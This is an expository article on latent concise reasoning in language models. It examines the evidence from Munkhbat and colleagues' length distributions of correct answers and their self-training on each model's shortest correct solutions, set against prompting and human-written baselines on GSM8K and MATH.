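# Latent concise reasoning in language models, and whether fine-tuning can surface it

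## Reasoning traces, sampling and the claim to be tested

Latent concise reasoning is an ability that some researchers attribute to large language models: solving a problem correctly in much less text than the model ordinarily writes. Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a model answers the same arithmetic question many times, its answers vary considerably in length, and some of the short ones are right. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) took those short correct answers as a sign of an ability that the model has but does not use by default, and proposed that a little further training could bring it out. The group, at the South Korean university KAIST, mainly wanted to reduce computing costs, but their idea is also relevant to how far a model's usual behaviour falls short of what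 it can do.

### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English runs to about 1.3 tokens per word, according to Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*. At each step the model takes the question, plus everything it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole answer $o = (t_1, \dots, t_N)$ to a question $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. In logarithms, with $\pi$ for the model:

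$$\log \pi(o \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. The procedure divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one makes the probabilities more even. If there are only two possible tokens and one has an 80% chance at temperature 1, its chance is 94% at temperature 0.5 and 67% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the procedure always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Researchers tend to use greedy decoding when they want one best guess and a higher temperature when they want variety. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) used temperature 0 for a single guess and 0.7 for a hundred.

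Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. This happens even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. They produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. The resulting tiny differences are sometimes enough to change which token the model picks. At ordinary temperatures the variation is deliberate and much larger. A model's default output distribution is the range of answers it gives under its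 ordinary prompt and sampling settings, with their probabilities.

### What the written steps are for

A reasoning trace, usually called a chain of thought in the research literature, is the text a model writes before its final answer. The usual explanation for why it helps is that each token gives the model another pass through its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and later steps can use the intermediate results already written down. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to solve school word problems by writing out the steps, and it got 20.6% of them right. When they trained it to give only the answer, it got 5.2%.

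So at least some of the trace helps the model reach its answer, though much of it may be unnecessary. Munkhbat and colleagues print an answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, to a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The answer states a plan and then goes through three numbered steps, the first of which only repeats that the robe takes 2 bolts of blue. The arithmetic consists of halving 2 and adding the result to 2. The extra text takes time to produce because a model generates output one token at a time, whereas it can process the tokens of a question in parallel.

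Most of the experiments on this subject use mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems at five levels of difficulty.
- MATH-500 is a random draw of 500 MATH test problems that comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).
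- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder competition with numerical answers; *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) uses the 30 problems of 2026.

### Training, chat models and long-thinking models

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In its simplest form, it adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in those examples more probable, which amounts to raising the sum in the formula above. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their style.

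Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no model solutions to imitate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the best-known case, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Fixed rules then gave each answer a reward $r_i$ for being correct and for keeping to the required format, and the training compared it with the rest of its group:

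$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the format reward is ignored, each correct answer has an $A_i$ of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A correct answer gets +1.73 whether it is 200 or 2,000 tokens long. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) states more generally that the method reinforces any trace that ends in the right answer.

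Over this training DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew to thousands of tokens. Late in the run the developers doubled its token budget, the most it could write before a cut-off, from 32,768 to 65,536. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point. A model trained to write a long trace of this sort before it answers is a long-thinking model; OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is the one that others set out to copy. Ordinary chat models explain their steps too, but usually in a few hundred tokens. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, compared two models of each kind:

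| Model | Kind | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | chat | 92.6% | 220 | 75.4% | 553 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | chat, for mathematics | 95.8% | 317 | 86.8% | 593 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | long-thinking | 94.8% | 773 | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | long-thinking | 96.4% | 1,056 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

The long-thinking models wrote roughly two to five times as much on grade-school problems, with almost no gain in accuracy. On MATH-500 they wrote four to five times as much and were clearly more accurate. The table doesn't show how much of that gain came from length, because the four models were trained differently, but the result makes it hard to dismiss all the extra text as waste.

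The two kinds also overlap. Qwen3 models can run with thinking switched on or off, and *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compared each model in both modes. On simple questions, thinking mainly helped models below about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### Earlier work, 2022 to 2024

Complaints about wordy reasoning predate the hypothesis. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, cut the worked examples in their prompts by over 20% and got the same solve rate or a slightly better one, although Renze and Guven note that the paper was later withdrawn over technical issues. In January 2024 Renze and Guven added "Be concise" and a terse example to the prompts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions were 48.7% shorter with no significant loss of accuracy overall, but GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell by about 28%. The same month Chiang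 and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, gave models questions that already contained the answers. The Llama-2 chat models calculated anyway in more than 80% of their responses, and were less accurate when they did. The largest was right 46.3% of the time when it calculated and 87.7% when it did not. In December 2024 Chen and colleagues reported a similar problem in long-thinking models, which they called overthinking. Asked for 2 plus 3, such models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary ones. On the mathematics benchmarks, more than 92% of the responses that contained the correct answer already had it in their first solution.

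This persists in later models. *SEER* (2025) found that prompting for brevity still gave mostly small savings, which varied from model to model. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured substantial overthinking in all six reasoning models it examined, which were open models with at most about 32 billion parameters.

### Why the default might be wordier than it has to be

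Munkhbat and colleagues find the wordiness unsurprising. People discovered step-by-step reasoning by trying new prompts on models that had not been trained to reason concisely. It seems to draw on worked procedures in the pretraining text, which were not written to save tokens. Developers have since added mathematics, code and synthetic solutions to the training data, but these do not promote brevity either.

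Training on human preferences may reward longer answers. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, a second program that scores answers as a human rater might. Chiang and Lee suspected that reward models score long answers higher, but they had no access to the real ones, so they used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as stand-ins. When given a long wrong answer and a short correct one, GPT-4 chose the wrong one 34% of the time, and ChatGPT did so consistently. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test used about 100 wrong answers and the short alternative was always a bare sentence giving the result, which a rater could reasonably find unhelpful.

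In principle, rewarding correct answers favors neither long nor short responses, as the example with 16 answers shows. In practice it often makes responses longer, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) treats as a known side effect. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), one cause is that when the method spreads an answer's score evenly over its tokens, a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one, so wrong answers get longer. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) points to another cause. In its experiments, responses grew longer even on questions where every sampled answer was correct. Every $A_i$ is zero on those questions, so they cannot have driven the growth. The more likely source is the hard questions, which train the same parameters and on which habits of checking and reconsidering help.

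The evidence is mixed. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this kind of training has often made responses shorter, even without a length penalty. In all of these accounts, training did not target brevity. That would explain why a model that can solve problems in fewer tokens might not do so, but it is not evidence that the model can.

### The hypothesis in three claims

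Munkhbat and colleagues judge whether a solution is short by comparing it with the model's other answers to the same question. The default length for a question is the average token count of the model's correct sampled answers, and a concise solution is a correct answer that uses fewer tokens. They preferred this average to the length of the greedy answer because the greedy answer may be wrong and can change with small differences in wording or rounding, as the Feynman test also suggests.

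Their hypothesis is one of elicitation, meaning that training gets the model to show an ability it already has and does not teach it a new one. It combines three claims, any of which could turn out false while the others look sound:

1. Short correct solutions are already present in the default output distribution.
2. Fine-tuning can make them the norm.
3. Accuracy survives the change.

Taken literally, the claim that short solutions are present is almost trivially true, because some correct answers to a question will be shorter than average unless all have the same length. The claim becomes interesting only if a fair number are much shorter, as with DeepSeekMath-7B, a small mathematics model that used less than half its default length in 8.37% of cases. The short answers also have to be real solutions. Cobbe and colleagues warn that checking the final answer lets through some flawed reasoning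 that happens to reach the correct result, and a lucky guess is likely to be short.

Even if real short solutions exist, training on them might not change much. A model could learn to be brief on the questions it trained on but return to its old length on new ones, or it could pick up a terse style without learning which steps it can leave out. Munkhbat and colleagues report that responses to test questions were 30% shorter on average, so the effect of training did carry over to some extent in their setting.

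The hypothesis is most likely to fail on accuracy, because the model could become brief and wrong. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length in mathematics and code, which suggests that cutting helps up to a point and then does harm. A benchmark average can hide this harm if most questions are easy. It can also make brevity look safer than it is, because hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports that correct answers are on average shorter than wrong ones across many models, but some of that pattern would appear even if length had no effect on accuracy. Comparing answers to the same question controls for this difference in difficulty.

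## The length distribution of correct answers

Before training anything, Munkhbat and colleagues looked for short correct solutions in their models' existing outputs. Their evidence is a set of curves and the 8.37% figure for DeepSeekMath-7B. The 8.37% figure is better evidence than the curves, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

### How the measurement works

The measurement covered five small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B are general chat models, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B specialize in mathematics. Munkhbat and colleagues gave each model the 7,473 GSM8K training questions, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The model wrote 16 answers to each question at temperature 0.7, with a token budget of 512. A program compared the final number in each answer with the known result, and the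 researchers dropped the wrong answers.

Easy problems take less writing, so the researchers divided each length by the default length for the same question. If $n_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct, and they have $L_{q,1}, \dots, L_{q,n_q}$ tokens, the normalized length of answer $i$ is

$$r_{q,i} = \frac{L_{q,i}}{\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{j=1}^{n_q} L_{q,j}}$$

Suppose a model gets a question right in 5 of its 16 attempts, using 90, 160, 190, 220 and 340 tokens. The default length is the mean of these, 200 tokens, so the normalized lengths are 45%, 80%, 95%, 110% and 170%. Three of the five answers are concise solutions by the definition, and the 90-token answer is less than half the default length. The 11 wrong answers don't affect these figures.

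Finally, the researchers pooled the normalized lengths from all questions and drew one smooth curve per model using kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a small bump and adds up the bumps. The area under the curve to the left of 100% is roughly the share of correct answers shorter than the default length. Because each bump spreads to both sides of its data point, the curve can extend slightly beyond the range of the data.

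All five curves have a large area below 100%, though some are wider than others. DeepSeekMath-7B was already the tersest of the five models, averaging 179 tokens per GSM8K solution against 298 for Qwen2.5-3B, yet 8.37% of its correct solutions were less than half the default length. Half is about 90 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, which is enough for a few lines of arithmetic. Munkhbat and colleagues report the 8.37% figure for DeepSeekMath-7B and give no equivalent for the other models.

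They found similar patterns on MATH with a token budget of 1,024. They also plotted plain token counts, and then character counts, because tokenizers differ and 200 Qwen tokens may not hold as much text as 200 Llama tokens. The differences between models stayed much the same in characters. This check helps when comparing models, but it has little bearing on the 8.37%, since each answer's length was divided by an average measured with the same tokenizer.

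### Mass below the mean

The normalized lengths for each question average exactly 100% by construction, so some are bound to fall below 100%. Munkhbat and colleagues interpret the area below 100% as a sign that the models can be more concise than their average output suggests, but on its own it isn't evidence of that. If a model's answers differed only in a stray "so" or "therefore", its curve would be very narrow, but about half of the area would still lie below 100%.

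Skew can push the share well above half. Answer length has a lower limit of zero but can extend far above the median. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sampled some prompts 100 times each. In its GSM8K examples, the longest answer was about three times the median length for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Open-ended chat is more extreme. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) used 1,000 chat prompts and found that the longest tenth of the answers made up 35.7% of the total length.

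A few long answers raise the mean and leave the ordinary ones below it. If four answers take 100 tokens and a fifth takes 200, the mean is 120. With the mean as the default length, the four ordinary answers all count as concise solutions, at 83% of the default. None of them would count if the default were the median, which is 100. Wang and colleagues prefer the median for this reason, although their aim is to predict answer lengths in order to schedule work on servers.

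The 8.37% of answers shorter than half the mean length could be fairly strong evidence of latent concise reasoning, because ordinary variation in length would probably produce far fewer. When Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per GSM8K question from Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.8, the answers to a typical question differed from their median by 11.5% on average. If lengths followed a bell curve with that much spread, only about 1 answer in 4,000 would fall below half the mean. The average deviation would have to be about 29% for 8.37% of answers to fall there. Real lengths skew to the right, which for a given spread usually leaves even fewer answers at the far left.

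A bell curve with DeepSeekMath-7B's left tail would have a standard deviation of 36% of the mean. *Beyond Prediction* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 0.6 and found that Qwen2-7B's standard deviations were between 10% and 35% of the mean on conversation and between 0% and 19% on reasoning tasks. It used only three prompts per dataset, and some of the reasoning answers were the same length because the model looped until it hit a limit.

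These comparisons are rough because the models differ, neither group dropped the wrong answers, and pooling questions whose answer lengths vary by different amounts produces longer tails than a typical question has. Even so, the gap is large enough that small variations in wording probably don't explain DeepSeekMath-7B's tail. The model seems to have a noticeably shorter way of answering at least some questions.

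It is less clear where that shorter way comes from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, describes a fine-tuning set of 776,000 examples in three formats: written reasoning, programs, and reasoning combined with calls to a tool. The developers annotated GSM8K and MATH problems in the tool format and added public collections that used the other two. So the model had probably been trained on solutions to some of the questions in the measurement, and it had learned several solution styles that may well differ in length. Its short answers could come from switching between these styles.

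That would not refute the hypothesis, since a terse style that the model seldom uses is still an ability it doesn't show by default. But the 8.37% would then be a fact about one model's training data, and we could infer little from it about language models in general. Repeating the measurement on GSM8K's test questions would at least exclude the familiar problems. Sorting the short answers by format would show whether they belong to a separate style.

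### Which questions have short solutions

It is tempting to read 8.37% as the chance that any given correct answer is very short. On that reading, the chance of finding at least one such solution among 16 correct answers is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0837)^{16} \approx 0.75$$

About three quarters of the questions would then offer a solution at less than half the default length, which would be a rich supply for anyone who wants to train on them. But the calculation assumes that every question has the same rate. The pooled figure would be the same if half the questions had twice the rate and the others had no very short solutions at all:

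| Share of questions with very short solutions | Rate on those questions | Chance of at least one in 16, on those questions | Share of all questions with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.37% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 16.74% | 95% | 47% |
| 20% | 41.85% | over 99.9% | 20% |

The last row is plausible, since it only requires that the remaining answers on a fifth of the questions average about 1.4 times the default length or more. Any unevenness between questions lowers the result, because the chance of at least one success rises ever more slowly as the rate goes up. So 75% is the most that the pooled figure allows, and the real share could be far smaller. That maximum also assumes 16 correct answers, and with eight it falls to 50%.

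The lengths of correct answers vary more on some questions than on others. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, measured this for Qwen3-4B after ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness. On MATH-500 questions that the original model solved more than three quarters of the time, the length of a correct answer differed from the mean for that question by 12% on average. On questions the original model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, the average difference was about 20%.

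Pooling also gives the most weight to questions that a model finds easy, because a question with 16 correct answers contributes eight times as many lengths to the curve as a question with two. This definition also makes very short solutions unlikely on hard questions. When only one answer is correct, its length is the average, so its normalized length is exactly 100%. When two are correct, one can fall below half the default length only if the other is more than three times as long.

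The 8.37% therefore mostly reflects questions that DeepSeekMath-7B usually gets right. On a simple problem, a model might halve its answer by leaving out the plan and the restatement of the question, as Llama-3.1-8B could have done with the robe problem. The shorter answer saves money and fits the definition of a concise solution, but it is weaker evidence that the model can *reason* concisely than a half-length solution to a problem with six dependent steps would be. The pooled curve doesn't separate the two cases.

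### What the wrong answers would have shown

The length distribution of correct answers shows what share of correct answers are short, but not what share of short answers are correct, which must be high if a model is to become briefer. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the published numbers barely constrain that second share. Out of 100 GSM8K answers, the model gets about 80 right, and about 7 of those are shorter than half the default length. The lengths of the 20 wrong answers are unknown. If none of them is that short, all the short answers are correct. If all of them are, only about a quarter of the short answers are correct.

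The true figure is probably towards the upper end, at least when a model chooses its own length, because wrong answers tend to be longer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this pattern even among answers well below the maximum length, so truncation can't be the only cause.

Pressure to be brief seems to reverse this. *From Long to Short* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to solve the MATH-500 problems within a set number of steps, with 16 samples per question. As the limit got tighter, the short answers became mostly wrong, even among those the model was most confident in. When a model answers briefly without being asked to, it may be because the problem was simple, which wouldn't mean that the model can be equally brief on request.

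### Token budgets

Some token-count plots have a small peak at 512, which Munkhbat and colleagues attribute to the token budget. Cut-offs can distort normalized lengths in either direction. An answer counts as wrong if the budget runs out before the model outputs its result, so the measurement excludes some of the longest solutions that would have been correct. This makes the default length too low and short solutions look less exceptional than they are. The effect is probably larger on MATH, where Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the test problems averaged 605 tokens against a sampling budget of 1,024, and it would be largest on hard problems.

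The opposite happens if a model states the right result and then fails to stop. Such an answer may still count as correct, with a length of 512 tokens, the limit. If two normal solutions take 150 tokens each and two others run on to the limit, the mean is 331 tokens. The normal solutions are then 45% of the mean, so they count as shorter than half the default length even though they aren't terse. Munkhbat and colleagues don't report how many of the answers at the limit were correct, so it is hard to know how often this happened. Trimming everything after the first stated result in each answer would show this.

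### Guesses and skipped reasoning

A short correct answer may also contain no real solution. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on a competition problem. The model wrote a page of work that looked relevant, then wrote that it was guessing and answered 80. The answer was correct but did not follow from the work. Answers in such competitions are usually whole numbers, so a guess can be right. This guess came after a long trace, but a model can also guess after a short one.

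Models can also answer some GSM8K questions correctly without writing any steps. When Munkhbat and colleagues fine-tuned their five models to give bare answers, the models used about three tokens and were right 19.7% of the time. DeepSeekMath-7B was right 24.0% of the time. Some of these correct answers may be guesses, and for others the model may have done the arithmetic internally. Both would appear in the length distribution as extremely concise reasoning.

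Bare answers probably don't explain all of DeepSeekMath-7B's tail. If bare answers were right 24% of the time, the model would have to skip its working in about 28 of every 100 answers to produce 7 short correct ones. It would get the other 21 wrong, which is more wrong answers than it gives in total. This argument fails if the model skips its working mainly on questions it finds very easy, where a bare answer is usually right. It also doesn't cover answers that leave out only some of the steps.

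The researchers knew about this problem, because they guarded against it elsewhere. They needed eight short worked examples from each model for one of their later methods. To find them, they sampled 128 answers to each of 128 training questions and went through the correct ones, starting with the shortest. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, had to approve every example. They told it to reject any answer that only stated the result, lacked explicit steps or contained faulty logic, and any problem that takes just one step. They did not apply this filter to the length distribution, and they don't report the share of short answers that GPT-4o rejected, which would have been useful.

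### Temperature and prompt

Changing the sampling temperature can change a model's default length. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with temperature 0.6 on 60 problems in each of two settings. At temperature 0.6, Llama-3.1-8B's traces on MATH were about 20% longer, while those of a small DeepSeek-R1 model on a different task were 3% shorter. Munkhbat and colleagues measured their length distributions at temperature 0.7 but tested their fine-tuned models with greedy decoding, so a model's average length in those distributions may not match its greedy-decoding average before fine-tuning. The spread of lengths is less sensitive to temperature, since Li and colleagues found high variance at every positive temperature they tried.

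The prompt affects answer length at least as much. Wang and colleagues gave 500 programming problems to Qwen2.5-7B with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The system prompt typically shortened the answers and often made their lengths more uniform. In *From Long to Short*, Llama-3.1-8B's whole length distribution shifted toward longer answers as the prompt allowed more steps.

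The 8.37% figure comes from a prompt that explicitly asked for step-by-step reasoning, which encourages a model to write more. Under a terser prompt, the default length might be 120 tokens, and a 90-token solution that had counted as less than half the default length would then count as 75% of it, though the model would be no less able to write it. Normalized length therefore depends on the prompt and temperature as well as the model. Comparing the widths of the five curves requires the same caution, since one prompt may suit some models better than others.

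### What a better measurement would report

He et al. come closer to providing the evidence needed to test the hypothesis, although they were studying how to train models with length rewards. They sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models on the GSM8K test set and MATH-500, at temperature 1.0 with a 16,384-token budget. They excluded questions with fewer than three correct answers and sorted the rest by how often the model solved them. They kept the wrong answers, which let them calculate accuracy at each length.

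Length made little difference on easy questions or on hard ones. On questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest near the mean length of correct answers or slightly below it, and fell on both sides. Much shorter answers to these questions exist, but they are less reliable than answers of ordinary length. This counts against the idea that a model could simply move to the short end of its distribution.

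The result is based on few questions, however. Qwen3-8B solved 1,148 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions in all 64 attempts, and only 25 questions were in the middle group. Across the three models and two benchmarks, that group had between 20 and 82 questions. The flat line for easy questions is also partly unavoidable, because accuracy can't vary with length on a question that the model always gets right. It is encouraging, though, that even the shortest of the 64 answers to each of those questions was correct.

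He and colleagues express length in standard deviations from the question's mean, which is less suitable here because it doesn't show how many tokens a short answer saves. In the example with five answers, the 90-token solution is 1.34 standard deviations below the mean of 200. If the lengths had been 189, 196, 199, 202 and 214, the shortest would also be 1.34 standard deviations below the mean, but it would save only 11 tokens. Ranking each question's answers by length, as *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) does, doesn't show the size of the saving either. Normalized length does, so it is worth keeping, preferably with the median in place of the mean.

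A study designed to test this hypothesis would report, for each question, the share of correct answers shorter than half the default length, and show how that share varies with difficulty. It would also report how often answers that short are correct. It would need more than 16 samples per question. If the true share is 8.37%, a sample of 16 correct answers will include no answers that short about a quarter of the time, so finding none is weak evidence of their absence. With 64 correct answers, the chance of finding none is less than 1%.

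Someone would still have to read the short answers, because correct answers with invalid steps are common enough to matter. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) has a labelling scheme for models that reason about images, which would also suit this task. It labels lucky guesses, where the result is right but the reasoning is wrong or irrelevant, and shortcuts, where the model skips important steps. It also separates concise reasoning, which includes the necessary steps, from insufficient reasoning. A second model could do most of the checking, as GPT-4o did for the eight examples, and only answers in the short tail would need it. Sampling would not take long either. With Llama-3.2-3B, Munkhbat and colleagues needed about an hour on one GPU to generate 16 answers to every GSM8K training question, so 64 would take about four hours.

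## Fine-tuning models on their own shortest correct answers

Munkhbat and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own shortest correct answers, chosen from the 16 per question used for the length curves. This shortened the models' answers by only about 12% on average. They had to put terse worked examples in the prompt first to reach their main result, a 30% reduction, so most of that reduction came from a prompted distribution rather than the default one.

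### The training method

The basic version combines best-of-N sampling, which here means drawing N answers and keeping the shortest correct one, with self-training, or fine-tuning a model on its own output:

1. Sample 16 answers to each training question from the model.
2. Discard every answer with a wrong final result.
3. Keep the shortest remaining answer to each question, and drop questions that have none.
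4. Fine-tune the original model on these answers for one epoch, a single pass through the data.

Training is short, with at most 469 updates of 16 examples each. Llama-3.2-3B took two minutes and 24 seconds to train on GSM8K using one GPU. The researchers trained on GSM8K and MATH separately and tested on the GSM8K test set and MATH-500. They included wrong answers when measuring answer length on the tests, because wrong answers also cost money to generate.

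The stronger version adds few-shot conditioning, in which the prompt includes eight worked examples and the model imitates their style when it answers the training questions. The researchers tried examples written by people, by GPT-4o and by the model itself. The fine-tuned model no longer needs the examples, so it doesn't have to process a long prompt with every question.

Prompting with eight terse examples can make a model's answers too brief for hard problems. The researchers therefore pooled the few-shot answers with the 16 ordinary ones and chose the shortest correct answer from the pool. Pooling mattered most with the human-written examples, which are simple grade-school math problems. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 44.4% to 31.8% after training on a single answer per MATH question sampled with those examples, but only to 42.0% with pooling. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*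 (2026) describes a similar problem in models that have had only pretraining. Longer worked examples generally improved their MATH-500 scores, and on harder problems the examples could limit how long the models reasoned.

### Two answers before and after

One GSM8K question is how much Cynthia spends on ice cream in 60 days if she eats one serving every night and buys cartons of 15 servings for $4 each. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B first wrote that it would break the problem into steps. It then worked through three numbered steps, including an explanation that one serving a night is one serving a day, and restated the result in a full sentence. After training with GPT-4o's examples and best-of-16 sampling, it started with the arithmetic and kept every necessary step: 60 servings, 60 / 15 = 4 cartons, 4 × $4 = $16.

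In one MATH-500 example, the fine-tuned model gave a correct and much shorter solution but left out the only valid justification. The problem asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). DeepSeekMath-7B originally tried to compute the angle as arctan(3/0), noted that this is undefined, and worked out the angle from the fact that the point lies straight above the origin. The fine-tuned model wrote that arctan(3/0) equals π/2. The selection step can't prevent this because it checks only the final result.

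### Results by method

The table gives accuracy and length as percentages of the models' results before fine-tuning with a standard step-by-step prompt, averaged over the five models. All few-shot rows use GPT-4o's examples.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K length | MATH accuracy | MATH length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "Be concise" | 99.9 | 88.5 | 102.7 | 92.7 |
| Prompt: fewer words, compact expressions | 98.3 | 77.1 | 101.6 | 85.3 |
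| Training on human solutions | 83.8 | 55.0 | 75.6 | 53.1 |
| Training on GPT-4o solutions | 97.7 | 67.6 | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| Self-training, 16 ordinary samples | 98.8 | 87.2 | 101.7 | 89.9 |
| Rational Metareasoning | 97.2 | 84.9 | 103.0 | 90.6 |
| Self-training, 1 few-shot and 16 ordinary samples | 99.9 | 73.2 | 101.9 | 87.6 |
| Self-training, 8 few-shot and 8 ordinary samples | 97.4 | 67.2 | 101.6 | 80.4 |
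| Self-training, 16 few-shot and 16 ordinary samples | 97.0 | 64.3 | 102.6 | 76.3 |

The last row gives the headline result, an average length reduction of 30% over the two benchmarks, but it uses twice as many samples as ordinary best-of-16. The row with eight samples of each kind is a fairer comparison because it also uses 16 samples in total. It shows a 26% reduction, compared with 11.5% when all 16 samples come from the default distribution.

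The ordinary samples contributed little to the overall reduction in length. They supplied only about 15% of the answers in the final training set, and leaving them out changed the average length only from 70.3% to 70.5% of the baseline. They were mainly useful for covering questions that the few-shot samples got wrong.

The two mathematics models differed sharply, which the average does not show. On GSM8K, DeepSeekMath-7B's answers became 26% shorter with ordinary samples alone and 32% shorter with the full method. This model also wrote 8.37% of its correct answers in less than half the default length, so its long left tail did translate into a large reduction. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers became only 6% shorter with ordinary samples but 59% shorter with the full method, while its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.7%. That model can evidently solve grade-school problems in far fewer tokens than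 it normally uses, though sixteen ordinary samples gave little sign of this.

Accuracy mostly held up, but not in every model. The gain on MATH was about one percentage point, or five questions out of 500, and is probably not a benefit of brevity. Two models improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. DeepSeekMath-7B improved the most, from 37.0% to 41.2%, but adding "Be concise" to its prompt also produced 41.2%, with almost no change in length. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points, and Gemma-2-2B lost about 6.

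### Instructions in the prompt

The effect of asking a model to be brief depended heavily on the model. The prompt "Be concise" shortened Llama-3.2-3B's GSM8K answers by 23%, but those of the two mathematics models by less than 1%. The researchers also wrote four prompts and tuned them on Llama-3.2-1B. The one with the best balance of length and accuracy asks for fewer words and more compact expressions. It shortened Llama-3.2-3B's answers by 35% with no loss of accuracy, but again barely shortened those of the mathematics models.

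Stronger wording could sharply reduce accuracy. Under a prompt that demanded as few words as possible, Qwen2.5-3B wrote an average of eight tokens per GSM8K question, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. The same prompt barely shortened Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers, from 306 tokens to 297. Another method had the model estimate how many tokens it needed and then told it to stay below that number. This roughly doubled the length of both mathematics models' answers.

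Munkhbat and colleagues conclude that prompting is unreliable, which is true across the five models. But the compact-expressions prompt cut length by 19% on average, more than self-training on ordinary samples did. For the three general chat models, even the full method had no clear advantage over this prompt. Gemma-2-2B's GSM8K answers averaged 145 tokens with the prompt and 153 after training, and its accuracy was 62.6% with the prompt and 59.3% after training. Llama-3.2-3B gave shorter answers after training than with the prompt, but was slightly less accurate.

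Training has its clearest advantage with the mathematics models, but much of the shortening there seems to come from the worked examples. With GPT-4o's eight examples in the prompt and no training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's GSM8K answers fell from 306 tokens to 163, and its accuracy stayed at 83%. A model that barely responds to written instructions may still imitate a style it is shown. Fine-tuning then makes that style permanent, and best-of-N selection shortens the answers further.

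### Solutions written by someone else

GSM8K and MATH come with short human-written solutions, which could be used instead of the model's own. Training on them roughly halved the length of the model's answers, but average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.7% on GSM8K and from 46.4% to 33.9% on MATH.

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 69.7% of problems right after training on human solutions and 80.7% after training on its own few-shot solutions. Its answers were about equally short, at 137 and 125 tokens respectively, so the source of the training text must have mattered, and brevity alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy.

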